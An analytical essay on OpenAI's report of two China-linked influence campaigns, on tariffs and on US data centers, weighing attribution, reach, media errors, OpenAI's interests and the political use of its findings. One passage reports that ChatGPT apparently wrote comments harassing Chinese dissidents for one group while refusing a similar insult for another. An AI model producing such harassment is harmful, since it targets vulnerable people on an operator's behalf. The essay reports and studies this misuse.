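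The electricity posts were also less typical of China than the tariff campaign. Linvill said that China tends to care more about what people think of China and its economy than about what they think of their neighbours, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). The tariff campaign fits this pattern better because it was about rivalry with China, even though its cartoons left China out. The electricity posts don't fit it because they were about an argument between Americans over who should pay for power stations. Both groups also harassed dissidents, which was more conventional.

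Linking to real news stories probably made the data-center accounts more believable. Someone who posts a local article with an angry comment looks like an ordinary resident, and a reader who follows the link will find a true story. The tariff users may have linked to news too, but OpenAI did not mention it.

The groups' office work suggests they had different jobs. The data-center users wanted help running their own accounts, while the tariff users wanted to know which protests and complaints might cause trouble inside China, and how to watch other people's accounts. Still, one firm could have done both jobs.

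Oddly, ChatGPT refused to insult Li for one group but apparently wrote comments harassing dissidents for the other. OpenAI did not explain the difference. A request to insult a named man may be easier to identify as abuse than a request for comments attacking a dissident's opinions. OpenAI may also have left some refusals out of its account of the tariff group.

### Was there any link between them?

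OpenAI did not explain why it treated the accounts as two clusters. The difference in subject would not have been enough to separate them, because both groups wrote about several unrelated subjects. The investigators probably also checked information that only OpenAI has, such as login and payment records, and did not find enough overlap to treat the accounts as one cluster.

OpenAI's report contains some indirect support for this. The company discussed images of President Marcos as a possible link between the tariff campaign and an older operation, but judged them insufficient. It would be strange to mention such a weak link and omit a stronger one between the report's two main subjects. But OpenAI may withhold some technical evidence so that operators do not learn what to hide.

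The similarities that OpenAI published are not very distinctive. Users in both groups probably worked from China, connected through VPNs and wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, as almost anyone using ChatGPT from the mainland would. Both groups also made cartoons for X and harassed dissidents, but so did the police operation that attacked Takaichi. OpenAI did not name the dissidents whom the tariff users harassed, so it is unclear whether Li was among them.

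The X accounts were also similar. The tariff accounts that OpenAI examined most closely had only a few posts, like the accounts Linvill found, and X appears to have suspended them as well. But spammers and propagandists often use such disposable accounts, so the similarity is weak evidence of a link between the campaigns. Accounts that posted both electricity comics and Trump cartoons would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI did not publish the lists that outsiders would need to find them.

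X's announcement in August 2026 of a suspected Chinese bot farm did not settle the question either. Some of the posts X showed had already appeared in OpenAI's report, and Linvill told Business Insider that the accounts were "very, very clearly connected" to the data-center campaign, The Next Web reported. Evidence that any of the bot farm's other accounts posted the tariff cartoons would be the first published link between the two campaigns.

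The evidence best fits two teams working separately in a similar environment. Both attacked American technology policy in the same winter, but this does not prove that Chinese officials wanted such attacks, because the shared theme may partly reflect OpenAI's choice of cases. OpenAI was writing a report about debates over AI and technology, so it would not have included a group that wrote only about, say, the South China Sea.

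### Reports that confused the two

The most important error in the coverage was attributing both campaigns to the contractor. OpenAI connected the contractor only to the data-center accounts, as Reuters, Axios and CyberScoop correctly reported. Fox 29 opened its article by saying OpenAI was accusing "a Chinese technology company" of trying to manipulate Americans on two issues, then described both groups as parts of that effort.

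OpenAI thought the contractor worked for provincial governments, but it could not tell whom the tariff users worked for. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) attributed to OpenAI the stronger finding that the operators were working "on behalf of Beijing". Its title also refers to "companies", although OpenAI described only one.

OpenAI's introduction could cause some of this confusion. After describing two clusters, it discusses the "targeting of OpenAI and US data center buildouts" and calls this "the operation", in the singular. But the X network around the tariff campaign attacked OpenAI, while the other group attacked data centers. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* also combined the two groups' requests when it reported that "the China-linked ChatGPT users" behind the data-center posts had asked for criticism of US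 tariffs.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says suspected fake China-linked accounts tried to sway the debate* also wrongly said the data-center campaign was the first Chinese foreign influence campaign to use OpenAI's models, citing Axios. Axios had reported only that OpenAI appeared to be seeing its first China-linked operation to use its models in the debate over AI data centers. OpenAI had already described several Chinese campaigns on other subjects, including "Uncle Spam" and "Sneer Review". Tom's Hardware mistakenly gave the data-center campaign the Category One rating for reach that OpenAI had given to "Tech and Tariffs".

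The Next Web also wrote that OpenAI had compared the data-center campaign with the 2022 attacks on rare-earth companies, but OpenAI made that comparison when discussing the tariff campaign. Still, the comparison fits the data-center campaign at least as well, because its users, like the 2022 operators, posed as worried Americans and wrote against industrial projects that residents can try to stop.

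## Did it reach or persuade anyone?

The campaign seems to have reached very few real people, and nobody has published evidence that it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI put it in Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which rates an influence operation by how far it spreads beyond its own accounts.

### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI's Ben Nimmo published *The Breakout Scale* in 2020, when he worked at Graphika. Investigators who expose an operation often can't tell whether it succeeded, because they don't know what its operators hoped to achieve. *The Breakout Scale* proposes rating operations by what researchers can observe from the moment a post appears: how many platforms the material is on, how many communities of users it has spread through, and who has repeated it.

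| Category | What happens to the material |
|---|---|
| One | It spreads within one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads within one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform |
| Three | It spreads through several communities on several platforms |
| Four | It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
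| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

An operation that calls for violence belongs in Category Six even if hardly anyone reads the call, so a higher category does not always mean a bigger audience.

OpenAI gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest rating because it had found the posts only on X, with "no evidence of breakout". The "ChatGPT compromise" accounts reposted some of the campaign's material, but OpenAI thought they were probably part of the same network, so their reposts don't count as spread. The rating is slightly uncertain because the operators also asked ChatGPT for Italian and Japanese text. If that text had spread among Italian and Japanese users of X, the campaign would have reached several communities and belonged in Category Two, but OpenAI reported no such posts.

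According to CyberScoop, Nimmo wrote OpenAI's report, so the scale's inventor probably applied it himself. OpenAI would hardly have chosen the lowest rating if it wanted to exaggerate the threat, though critics question its motives for publicising the campaigns.

CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had rated the two campaigns "a 1 and 2", but OpenAI's report rates only "Tech and Tariffs". The 2 almost certainly belongs to the data-center campaign, because OpenAI says that group's material went out on multiple platforms, which is enough for Category Two even if it stayed within one community. CyberScoop may have heard the second rating at OpenAI's press briefing. The difference in ratings is weak evidence about which campaign had more readers, because operators can post a cartoon on two platforms without anyone seeing it.

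### Engagement on X

OpenAI wrote that most of the posts it identified "generated little or no observable engagement", meaning visible reactions such as likes, reposts and replies. The company did not publish how many posts it found or how many reactions they received, so it is unclear how much engagement "little" means. "Most" implies that some posts did better, but OpenAI did not describe them.

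OpenAI found no evidence that authentic accounts with a wide reach had amplified the false story about stolen ChatGPT data, or that the story had spread beyond X. Real users with small followings may still have repeated it.

Low engagement usually means a small audience, since widely read posts nearly always collect some likes. But many people read a post without reacting to it. X displays how many times each post has been shown, which would measure the audience better, but OpenAI did not give those figures. Readers can also share a screenshot in a private chat, which leaves no trace on the original post.

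OpenAI did not say how many of the comments were replies, which may be a more serious gap in the evidence. The operators asked for short, colloquial comments, and an account with no followers can post one in reply to a famous person, where thousands of people might scroll past it. There is also no information about readers in Italy, Japan or Taiwan.

Engagement is the wrong test for some of the group's work, such as the comments its users also generated to harass Chinese dissidents. An insult reaches its intended audience once the dissident reads it, even if nobody else does. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more broadly that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but works less well for those that don't need wide exposure. Its example is an influence-for-hire service that the AI company Anthropic exposed in 2025, whose operators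 used fake personas to promote clients' political messages. Anthropic called for additional ways to evaluate operations that depend on building relationships and joining communities.

Engagement figures can also overstate the size of an audience. DiResta points out that some accounts in a network often write the posts while others amplify them. A count of reposts of the campaign's claim about hacked mobile networks would have included those by the "ChatGPT compromise" accounts.

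In the University of Michigan video lesson *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, Nimmo himself discusses the problems with using engagement statistics like these to measure impact. He recommends asking where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. Those questions are better for identifying a breakout, but the answers still don't show whether anyone believed the story.

To find out whether the campaign persuaded anyone, researchers would have to compare what people did with what they would have done without it. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that this comparison is the only rigorous test of influence, and that platform statistics are useful only as a step towards it. In practice, researchers might compare people who saw the posts with similar people who did not. Nobody has published such a study of "Tech and Tariffs", and it would probably find nothing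 because so few people read the posts. Analysts can instead use the Breakout Scale, which gauges impact without measuring changes in the audience's behaviour, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains.

### What 700,000 fake tweets achieved in 2022

Engagement figures of the kind OpenAI left out are available for an older case. On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts of six fake networks that had commented on that year's US midterm elections. Technical evidence linked three of the networks to China and three to Iran. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) reported in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 percent, had no likes.

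The true failure rate may have been a little lower, because the total appears to include retweets, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original author.

Engagement also varied widely between networks. One Iran-linked network had only 16 accounts but collected nearly 1.36 million likes on 24,579 tweets, an average of about 55 per tweet. Much of that total went to a single account that posed as an American opponent of Trump. It gained 24,319 followers by joining a community whose members follow each other back, and several dozen of its tweets had more than 5,000 engagements each. At the other extreme, a China-linked network of three accounts posing as Floridians never got more than 78 likes on a tweet.

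Likes on Twitter did not reflect all of the influence. Another account linked to Iran, 10Votes81, posed as a progressive campaign group. It had 2,244 followers, and its most popular tweet received 612 engagements. Yet a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared its endorsement on Facebook, several politicians' accounts thanked it for its support, and a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets. What appears to have been the same operator also seems to have helped moderate a political forum on Reddit. Under Nimmo's definitions, the television coverage and the candidate's post could justify rating the account Four or Five.

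"Tech and Tariffs" is unlikely to have had a similar hidden success. The people behind 10Votes81 spent more than a year building an identity and talking to real activists, while the tariff accounts that OpenAI examined most closely were too new and short-lived to win anyone's trust.

### X's bot farm and Linvill's check

Outsiders learned more about the data-center campaign after X announced on 27 August 2026 that it had discovered the bot farm. Only about 200 of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy.

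Linvill searched for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He thought X had probably suspended them before they could gain a following. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider, according to The Next Web.

Linvill's search is the closest thing to an independent measurement of either campaign, but it is incomplete. It could not find accounts that had never used the hashtag, and it found 59 accounts, less than a third of the 200 that X counted. It also missed some of those accounts' posts, since it returned 90 and 59 accounts posting two or three times each would have produced at least 118. Linvill's claim that nobody saw the posts goes slightly further than the data, because people can see a post without reacting to it. But brand-new accounts with no following could not have had many readers.

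X's statement, quoted in Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, concerned AI and energy policy, not tariffs. The accounts that posted the Trump cartoons may have been among the bot farm's other 199,800 accounts, whose posts X did not describe, or may have been unrelated to it. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no figures for reach or engagement. A researcher could repeat Linvill's search using the wording in OpenAI's screenshots of the tariff posts, but nobody appears to have published the results of such a search.

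By 1 September, X's announcement had 3.2 million views. If Linvill is right, almost everyone who has seen the data-center posts saw them because X exposed them. The Trump cartoons also probably reached far more people through OpenAI's report and news coverage than through the accounts that first posted them.

### Opinions that people already held

Many Americans had their own reasons to dislike the tariffs. In a March 2026 Harris poll, seven in ten said they were paying more, which they could have learned from shop prices or ordinary news. The poll also can't show whether the campaign's argument convinced anyone, because people can resent higher prices without believing that America wants to dominate technology.

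The campaign's January posts could not have caused the later rise in opposition to data centers, because the 90 posts did not get a single like. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August found that 61 percent of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 percentage points since February and March, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Because the rise followed the posts, someone could easily give the campaign too much credit for it.

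In August, Texas governor Greg Abbott was freezing data-center construction in the state. If the operation had caused that decision, it would belong in Category Six. Abbott said that China was trying to influence the debate, but that he had acted after listening to constituents and that "none of that has anything to do with China".

Nimmo took the same view of both campaigns. "The debate existed already," he told reporters, and he said OpenAI had seen no signs that the attempt to interfere in it had succeeded. CyberScoop adds that operators can make their work look more effective than it was by attaching themselves to a popular cause. A contractor in China could also show a client a poll of angry Americans alongside its cartoons and let the client assume a connection, though there is no evidence that this group did so.

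### Does AI make propaganda more productive or persuasive?

AI-written propaganda can persuade people who read it. Goldstein and colleagues tested this with GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). Among participants who read GPT-3's propaganda, 43.5 percent agreed with the main claim, compared with 24.4 percent of a control group, according to the summary in *When Agents Persuade* (2026). The "Tech and Tariffs" users had much better models. But an operator on X has to find readers first, whereas the researchers gave participants the text to read.

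AI has also helped a real operation produce more. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators at first copied articles from other sites almost word for word. In September 2023 they began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles with a political slant, which they revealed by publishing some of the model's notes along with the text.

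Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the site started using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. In a survey experiment, the AI-assisted articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. The operators may have made other changes at the same time, so AI might not explain the whole increase.

The tariff group also apparently lacked DC Weekly's means of distributing stories. DC Weekly belonged to a network that spread its stories through social media and news outlets in several countries. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The routine AI-written articles mostly served to make the site look like a real newspaper.

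Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested a tactic closer to the tariff group's bulk requests for short comments. They took repeated posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19, and had ChatGPT reword them. They divided 1,200 participants into groups that saw identical posts, reworded posts or control posts.

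Participants who saw the reworded posts thought more of the public agreed with the campaign's general story than the control group did. Identical posts had no statistically significant effect on this estimate, but the difference between the two kinds of post was small enough to be due to chance. Only the identical posts made participants less willing to share them. Neither kind significantly increased belief in the false claims across all participants, although the reworded posts raised belief in the exact claims more among Republicans than among Democrats.

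*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar aim in Taiwan, one of the places the tariff group wanted to reach. People who counter propaganda there saw deception as part of a wider effort to distort how common certain views appear online. Daepp and colleagues also found that AI made communicating across languages more efficient and helped propagandists avoid detection. The tariff group, which wrote its prompts in Chinese and wanted posts in English, Italian and Japanese, would have benefited from both.

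The posts could create a false impression of agreement only if the same person saw several of them. That was unlikely for accounts with few or no followers, unless the operators placed many comments under the same popular post.

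## How far can OpenAI's account be trusted, and what was made of it?

Most of what the public knows about "Tech and Tariffs" comes only from OpenAI. The many news stories add little confirmation, because reporters relied on the same OpenAI report and the same call with Nimmo. The company is probably right about what the users typed and what ChatGPT wrote for them. Its judgment about how the X accounts were connected is less certain, and its view of the campaign's importance is an opinion from a company with a stake in the matter.

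### Who can check what

DiResta, who spent years examining fake networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains that a platform can normally see the internet addresses, login patterns and devices behind an operation. Outside researchers can't, but they can follow the operation from one platform to another. Even the platform's data may show only that someone ran a network from China, not who it was or whether the government ordered it.

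Two companies hold the private evidence about this campaign. OpenAI has the prompts, ChatGPT's replies and the account records. X has the login records of the accounts that posted the cartoons, and may still have their posts.

| OpenAI's finding | Who has the evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT produced the comments and cartoons | OpenAI | None published |
| The users were probably in China and used police vocabulary | OpenAI | None published |
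| The X accounts were probably fake | X, and anyone who saved the posts | X appears to have suspended the accounts OpenAI examined most closely, but gave no public reasons |
| The data-theft accounts were probably in the same network | X, and anyone who saved the posts | None published |
| Most posts got little or no engagement | X, and anyone who saved the posts | None published for the tariff posts |
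| The stories of stolen ChatGPT data were false | OpenAI | None published |

The public evidence was already disappearing when OpenAI published. Once X suspends an account, visitors can no longer read its posts, so a researcher who began work on 10 June would have needed copies saved earlier. OpenAI's screenshots show that a post existed and what it looked like, but not that ChatGPT wrote it or that it was typical of the rest.

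The claim that ChatGPT wrote the posts is nevertheless one of the safest in the report, because OpenAI can compare them with its own records. Deciding that a stranger's account is fake, or that two sets of accounts have the same owner, takes much more judgment, and an outsider with the same posts might disagree.

*Americans' Opposition to Data Centers Has Nothing to Do with China* (Gong and Hu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, rejected OpenAI's account, saying that the company and American politicians had provided no evidence. That is wrong about OpenAI, which published screenshots and described the users' prompts. The article could fairly have complained that readers have to take the company's word for where this material came from. The article dealt only with data centers and did not mention the tariff group.

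### OpenAI's stake in the findings

CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI "is not a neutral party", because it has been raising money to build data centers in the United States. Local opposition can delay those projects, so the company benefits if people associate the opposition with China. OpenAI was also a target of the false stories about stolen data.

The report's language reflects these interests. OpenAI opened by describing its mission as building "democratic AI", called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership, and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", a play on the Communist Party's phrase "socialism with Chinese characteristics". A reader could easily conclude that opposing a data center weakens democracy.

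The timing was also convenient for OpenAI. Five days earlier, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had reported that pro-AI groups were blaming China and other countries for what they believed were automated posts against data centers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the findings echoed recent rhetoric from others in the industry. But OpenAI had issued threat reports in June 2025, October 2025 and February 2026, so another in June was not unusual. The choice of subject is more suggestive, because the June 2025 report covered operations from several countries, while this one covered two Chinese groups and presented both as attacks on American AI and technology policy.

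OpenAI has no obvious commercial reason to defend tariffs, so it had little to gain by misdescribing the cartoons. Its account of the data-theft stories warrants more caution, because OpenAI was judging its own attackers and vouching for its own security, and it left out the theft at Mixpanel.

The comparison with the rare-earth companies is also less independent than it looks. OpenAI supported it by citing ASPI's research on the Lynas campaign. Albert Zhang, one of the two investigators who presented the findings in June, was an analyst at ASPI before joining OpenAI, and is apparently the Zhang who wrote the Lynas article. That experience is a good qualification for the job, but it means the parallel may come from one person recognising a pattern they had described before.

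The report also has much in its favor. OpenAI rated the campaign's impact low and hedged its attribution, and Nimmo insisted that the debate was genuine. The company also disclosed embarrassing facts, including that people had used its product to write propaganda and harass dissidents.

The report's conclusion goes further than its findings. In it, OpenAI wrote that such themes could nudge audiences towards distrust of American institutions and companies "to help Beijing gain a strategic advantage in AI development". For the tariff group, that aim is mostly an inference.

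### Why publish an operation that failed?

OpenAI argues that a failed campaign still reveals what its operators want and which arguments they are trying out. It expects Chinese operators to return to these themes and wants other companies, governments and the public to recognise them.

DiResta criticises how X and the government have handled such cases, but she agrees that failed operations are worth disrupting, because a network left alone can build up legitimacy. An account is easy to remove while it has no followers, but once real activists have trusted it for a year, removing it does more damage and some of them may defend it.

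This is a stronger argument for banning accounts than for publicising them. OpenAI could have banned the users and sent X the details privately, and X appears to have acted already in this case. Publication helps other investigators most when it includes account names and full texts, which OpenAI left out. The public did learn that such campaigns exist and that this one achieved little, but many of the politicians and commentators who took up the subject didn't mention how little it achieved.

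### What Washington did with the report

Congressional Republicans were investigating China's role in opposition to data centers before OpenAI published anything. *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) reports that on 4 June Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, led a letter asking the administration to look into it. Gizmodo reported that the letter requested a briefing by 18 June from the FBI director and two presidential science advisers, and cited a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that mostly promotes cryptocurrency.

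Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Justice Department on the same day that OpenAI published its account, but his letter mentioned neither OpenAI nor tariffs (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). He wanted an investigation of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, and cited more than $2 billion that foreign-funded charities had reportedly given to US advocacy groups. The blogger Masley traced that figure to the Bitcoin Policy Institute and found that it covered mostly European donations to climate and other causes over about ten years (*I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*). The Washington Times (2026) reported that Cotton, as chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had "disclosed" the Chinese effort. That wording could suggest he drew on secret intelligence, but the letter relied on public reports.

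John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, responded to OpenAI in a committee press release, *Moolenaar* (2026). The release mentions tariffs once, in its summary of the findings, and Moolenaar's own statement is only about data centers. His statement is fairly measured. He said that Americans had legitimate questions about data centers and that the Communist Party was exploiting an open debate. The release also quotes OpenAI as finding "no authentic engagement", but that phrase does not appear in OpenAI's report, which says that neither campaign appeared to have gained "much" authentic engagement.

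Later letters used the report to support a different accusation. In a letter of 21 July, released by the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026), six House members cited OpenAI in their first footnote. They asked the Justice Department to investigate whether advocacy groups and nonprofits had broken disclosure rules such as the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for foreign interests to register. On 23 September, Moolenaar and Jason Smith, the chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, wrote to the tax authorities asking them to examine nonprofits over data-center campaigns, according to Nomani and Mizell (2026), in *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*. *Investigations of US Nonprofits*, a tracker kept by the nonprofit-law group ICNL, lists OpenAI's report among that letter's sources.

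OpenAI described people in China with ChatGPT accounts and fake profiles, and did not accuse any American nonprofit. Its findings are therefore not evidence of who pays for protests in Virginia or Utah.

Scrutiny of Singham's network continued into the autumn. Gooden and the other signatories cited a June Fox News report that a Justice Department grand jury was examining Singham's funding of left-wing groups. ICNL lists subpoenas to three organisations in July and further letters to them on 13 October. None of these steps concerned the tariff accounts.

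### The argument for sanctions and investigations

FDD, the Washington think tank, proposed that the government expose and sanction Chinese contractors who run influence operations and the officials who hire them. It also suggested visa restrictions and tighter export controls. It recommended giving companies targeted by such operations diplomatic and legal support, including intelligence that would help them sue.

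The proposal makes most sense for private contractors, who work for money and so may turn down a job that puts their foreign customers, bank accounts or travel at risk. Banning their ChatGPT accounts has almost no effect on them, because they can open new ones. But FDD wrote only about the data-center campaign, for which OpenAI had found a probable contractor. Nobody has identified a person or company to sanction for "Tech and Tariffs". The help for companies would suit OpenAI's complaint about the data-theft stories well, although FDD did not mention those stories, and OpenAI would still need to know whom to sue.

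There is also a good argument for investigations, which could uncover campaigns that never used OpenAI's products. Congress can demand documents that journalists and academics cannot get. At a House hearing on 15 September, the subcommittee's chairman, Bill Huizenga, said the aim was to expose hidden funding and artificial amplification without restricting protected speech, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). The panel's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny but wanted Congress to look at Trump's foreign business relationships too.

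Lawmakers could have used these powers to test OpenAI's claims by asking the company and X for the account lists and posts. The letters described above went to government agencies and nonprofits instead.

### Why did the tariff campaign attract less attention?

Journalists and politicians had the same information about both campaigns. Reuters mentioned tariffs before data centers in its opening sentence. Bloomberg's headline mentioned only data centers, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* gave the tariff accounts one sentence.

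OpenAI encouraged this emphasis. When it explained why the findings mattered, it mentioned the targeting of OpenAI and data centers but not tariffs.

Money and votes probably mattered more. According to Axios, Republicans had cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of data-center projects in Virginia alone. Nickel and colleagues described the issue as a flashpoint before the midterm elections. Officials were deciding whether to allow particular data centers, and an accusation of foreign meddling could affect those decisions, whereas the tariff cartoons weren't tied to any such decision.

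The data-center story also involved Americans whom Republicans could investigate, since they were already pursuing Singham's network. The tariff campaign involved only anonymous accounts that X had suspended. Two other possible motives are conjecture, as no politician is on record explaining why they ignored the subject. Republicans may have found it awkward to accuse Americans who agreed with the campaign of repeating Chinese propaganda, because so many voters thought the tariffs had raised their costs. Democrats who opposed the tariffs may have seen no reason to advertise that Chinese operators agreed with them.

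### The risk to people with real objections

Gizmodo called the report a "considerable boon" for Republicans who want to blame foreigners for opposition to AI, and said it was also convenient for technology companies. A company can present building over its opponents' objections as patriotism if those opponents are part of a foreign plot. Gizmodo accepted that the threat was real but argued that a worry can be legitimate even when foreigners exploit it.

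DiResta made a similar point with an example from the left, where some people dismissed opponents as "Russian bots" after the 2016 election. DiResta fears the same mistake over data centers. Linvill told NPR, in the story carried by Michigan Public, that the people talking about data centers were "real people with real passions". According to Masley, he has also argued that a Chinese government serious about secretly shaping this debate probably wouldn't use OpenAI's product. That is a reasonable ground for doubting that the central government directed the campaign, though the police employee in OpenAI's February report was just as careless.

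One such accusation has already gone wrong. Kevin O'Leary, a television investor planning an enormous data center in Utah, claimed that a local nonprofit and a political consultancy were working for the Chinese government. NPR found that the nonprofit's revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. On 25 June O'Leary admitted he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding, and Masley writes that most of those O'Leary had named sued for defamation. O'Leary made the first accusations before OpenAI's report, so the report did not cause them, but they show that ordinary opponents can be accused without evidence when the theory spreads.

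Some commentators went far beyond OpenAI's evidence. *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cited the report and called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the data-center debate, though OpenAI had found no sign that either campaign influenced anyone. Even Sam Lyman, a prominent accuser who wrote the Bitcoin Policy Institute's reports, was more careful. He told the September hearing that there was a foreign campaign against American AI, but that Americans also had "genuine concerns" about data centers.

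### Should a company turn users' chats into intelligence?

A more basic objection concerns how OpenAI got its evidence. Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, raised it in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, which the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado republished. She was writing in 2025 about an earlier OpenAI threat report and NPR's coverage of it, but her argument applies equally to this report.

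Bender argued that OpenAI was taking on a government's job without the legal limits that governments face. The police may need a warrant to read private messages, while a company can search its own records. Those records also cover people who never used ChatGPT, because users write about friends, patients or colleagues. Many users confide in the chatbot without realising that they are creating a written record held by the company. Bender also thought that the reports made OpenAI look like a defender against China while distracting from its responsibility for the tool, and that they portrayed Chinese people in general as the enemy.

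OpenAI can reply that it cannot stop misuse without looking for it. A company that never examined suspicious accounts would leave its product open to anyone who wanted to harass dissidents or design a surveillance system, as users in this group did. Closing an account is also much milder than the penalties a government can impose.

That reply justifies enforcing the rules, but it is less convincing as a defence of publishing what users wrote, especially when OpenAI's "Intelligence and Investigations" team chooses which cases to publish and nobody outside the company can review the choice. People who write in Chinese through a VPN have particular reason to worry, because OpenAI counted both among its clues.

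Publishing the full prompts would let outsiders judge whether the police vocabulary was as distinctive as OpenAI claimed, but it would also expose the prompts of anyone the investigators had mistakenly included in the cluster.

### How outside checking shrank

Until a few years ago, researchers could often examine this kind of evidence because Twitter and other platforms shared posts from the fake networks they removed with independent teams, and sometimes with the public. According to DiResta, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses between 2019 and 2024. Its researchers studied whom the accounts impersonated, how they coordinated and whether anyone paid attention. Their evidence did not always support the platform's description of a network. They wrote about covert accounts run by Pentagon-linked contractors as well as those run by America's rivals.

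Twitter released data on the 2022 midterm networks one day before Elon Musk bought the company. Musk shared a post promoting the Stanford analysis, but within months congressional investigators and his allies were describing contacts between platforms, researchers and officials as a censorship scheme. DiResta, citing the Washington Post, writes that by early 2024 X had largely withdrawn from arrangements for sharing information about such networks with other companies. Stanford's team found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them as fake, including 81 linked to China.

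DiResta says the Stanford observatory closed under political pressure. The government also dismantled the Global Engagement Center, the State Department office charged with countering foreign propaganda. Sarah Rogers, the department's under secretary for public diplomacy, accuses the center of "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election. DiResta, who helped run the research partnership involved, replies that the center sent it 15 relevant tips, that the researchers thought nine were worth raising with a platform, and that none of the tips included a removal request. DiResta is defending their own work, but the numbers come from documents that Congress has released. Critics can still object that a tip that comes from the government may put pressure on a platform, even if nobody asks for a removal.

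Clemson, Graphika and ASPI still investigate such networks, and DiResta notes that a State Department contractor recently advertised for people to analyse foreign propaganda. But independent researchers now have to work mostly from what they can collect themselves. OpenAI and X, which have the best evidence about "Tech and Tariffs", both have an interest in data centers, since Musk owns an AI business as well as X. Nearly three months passed between OpenAI's report and X's announcement of a bot farm, a delay that DiResta found remarkable because platforms used to discuss such cases with each other.

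### What published data would allow

OpenAI could release the names of the X accounts it identified, with the text and time of every post it saved. X could add the posts it removed and the number of times it displayed each one. Researchers could then do several things that nobody outside the companies can do now:

- count the accounts that quoted the unrelated tweet, and see whether they had other signs of being fake
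- compare the posting dates with the tariff threat, the plenum and the Busan truce
- look for accounts that posted both Trump cartoons and electricity comics
- find out how many posts were about tariffs, and whether any appeared in Italian or Japanese
- check whether comments without likes had nevertheless reached readers as replies to popular accounts

Releasing the material only to approved researchers, as Twitter did in 2022, would reduce the risk of exposing a real person whom OpenAI had mistaken for an operator. It would also make it harder for operators to study how the company caught them.

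Posts alone would not reveal who ran the campaign. A reviewer would need the prompts and login records held by OpenAI to test the claims about police vocabulary and the grouping of the ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI could allow this under a confidentiality agreement and let the reviewer publish a verdict without quoting the users.
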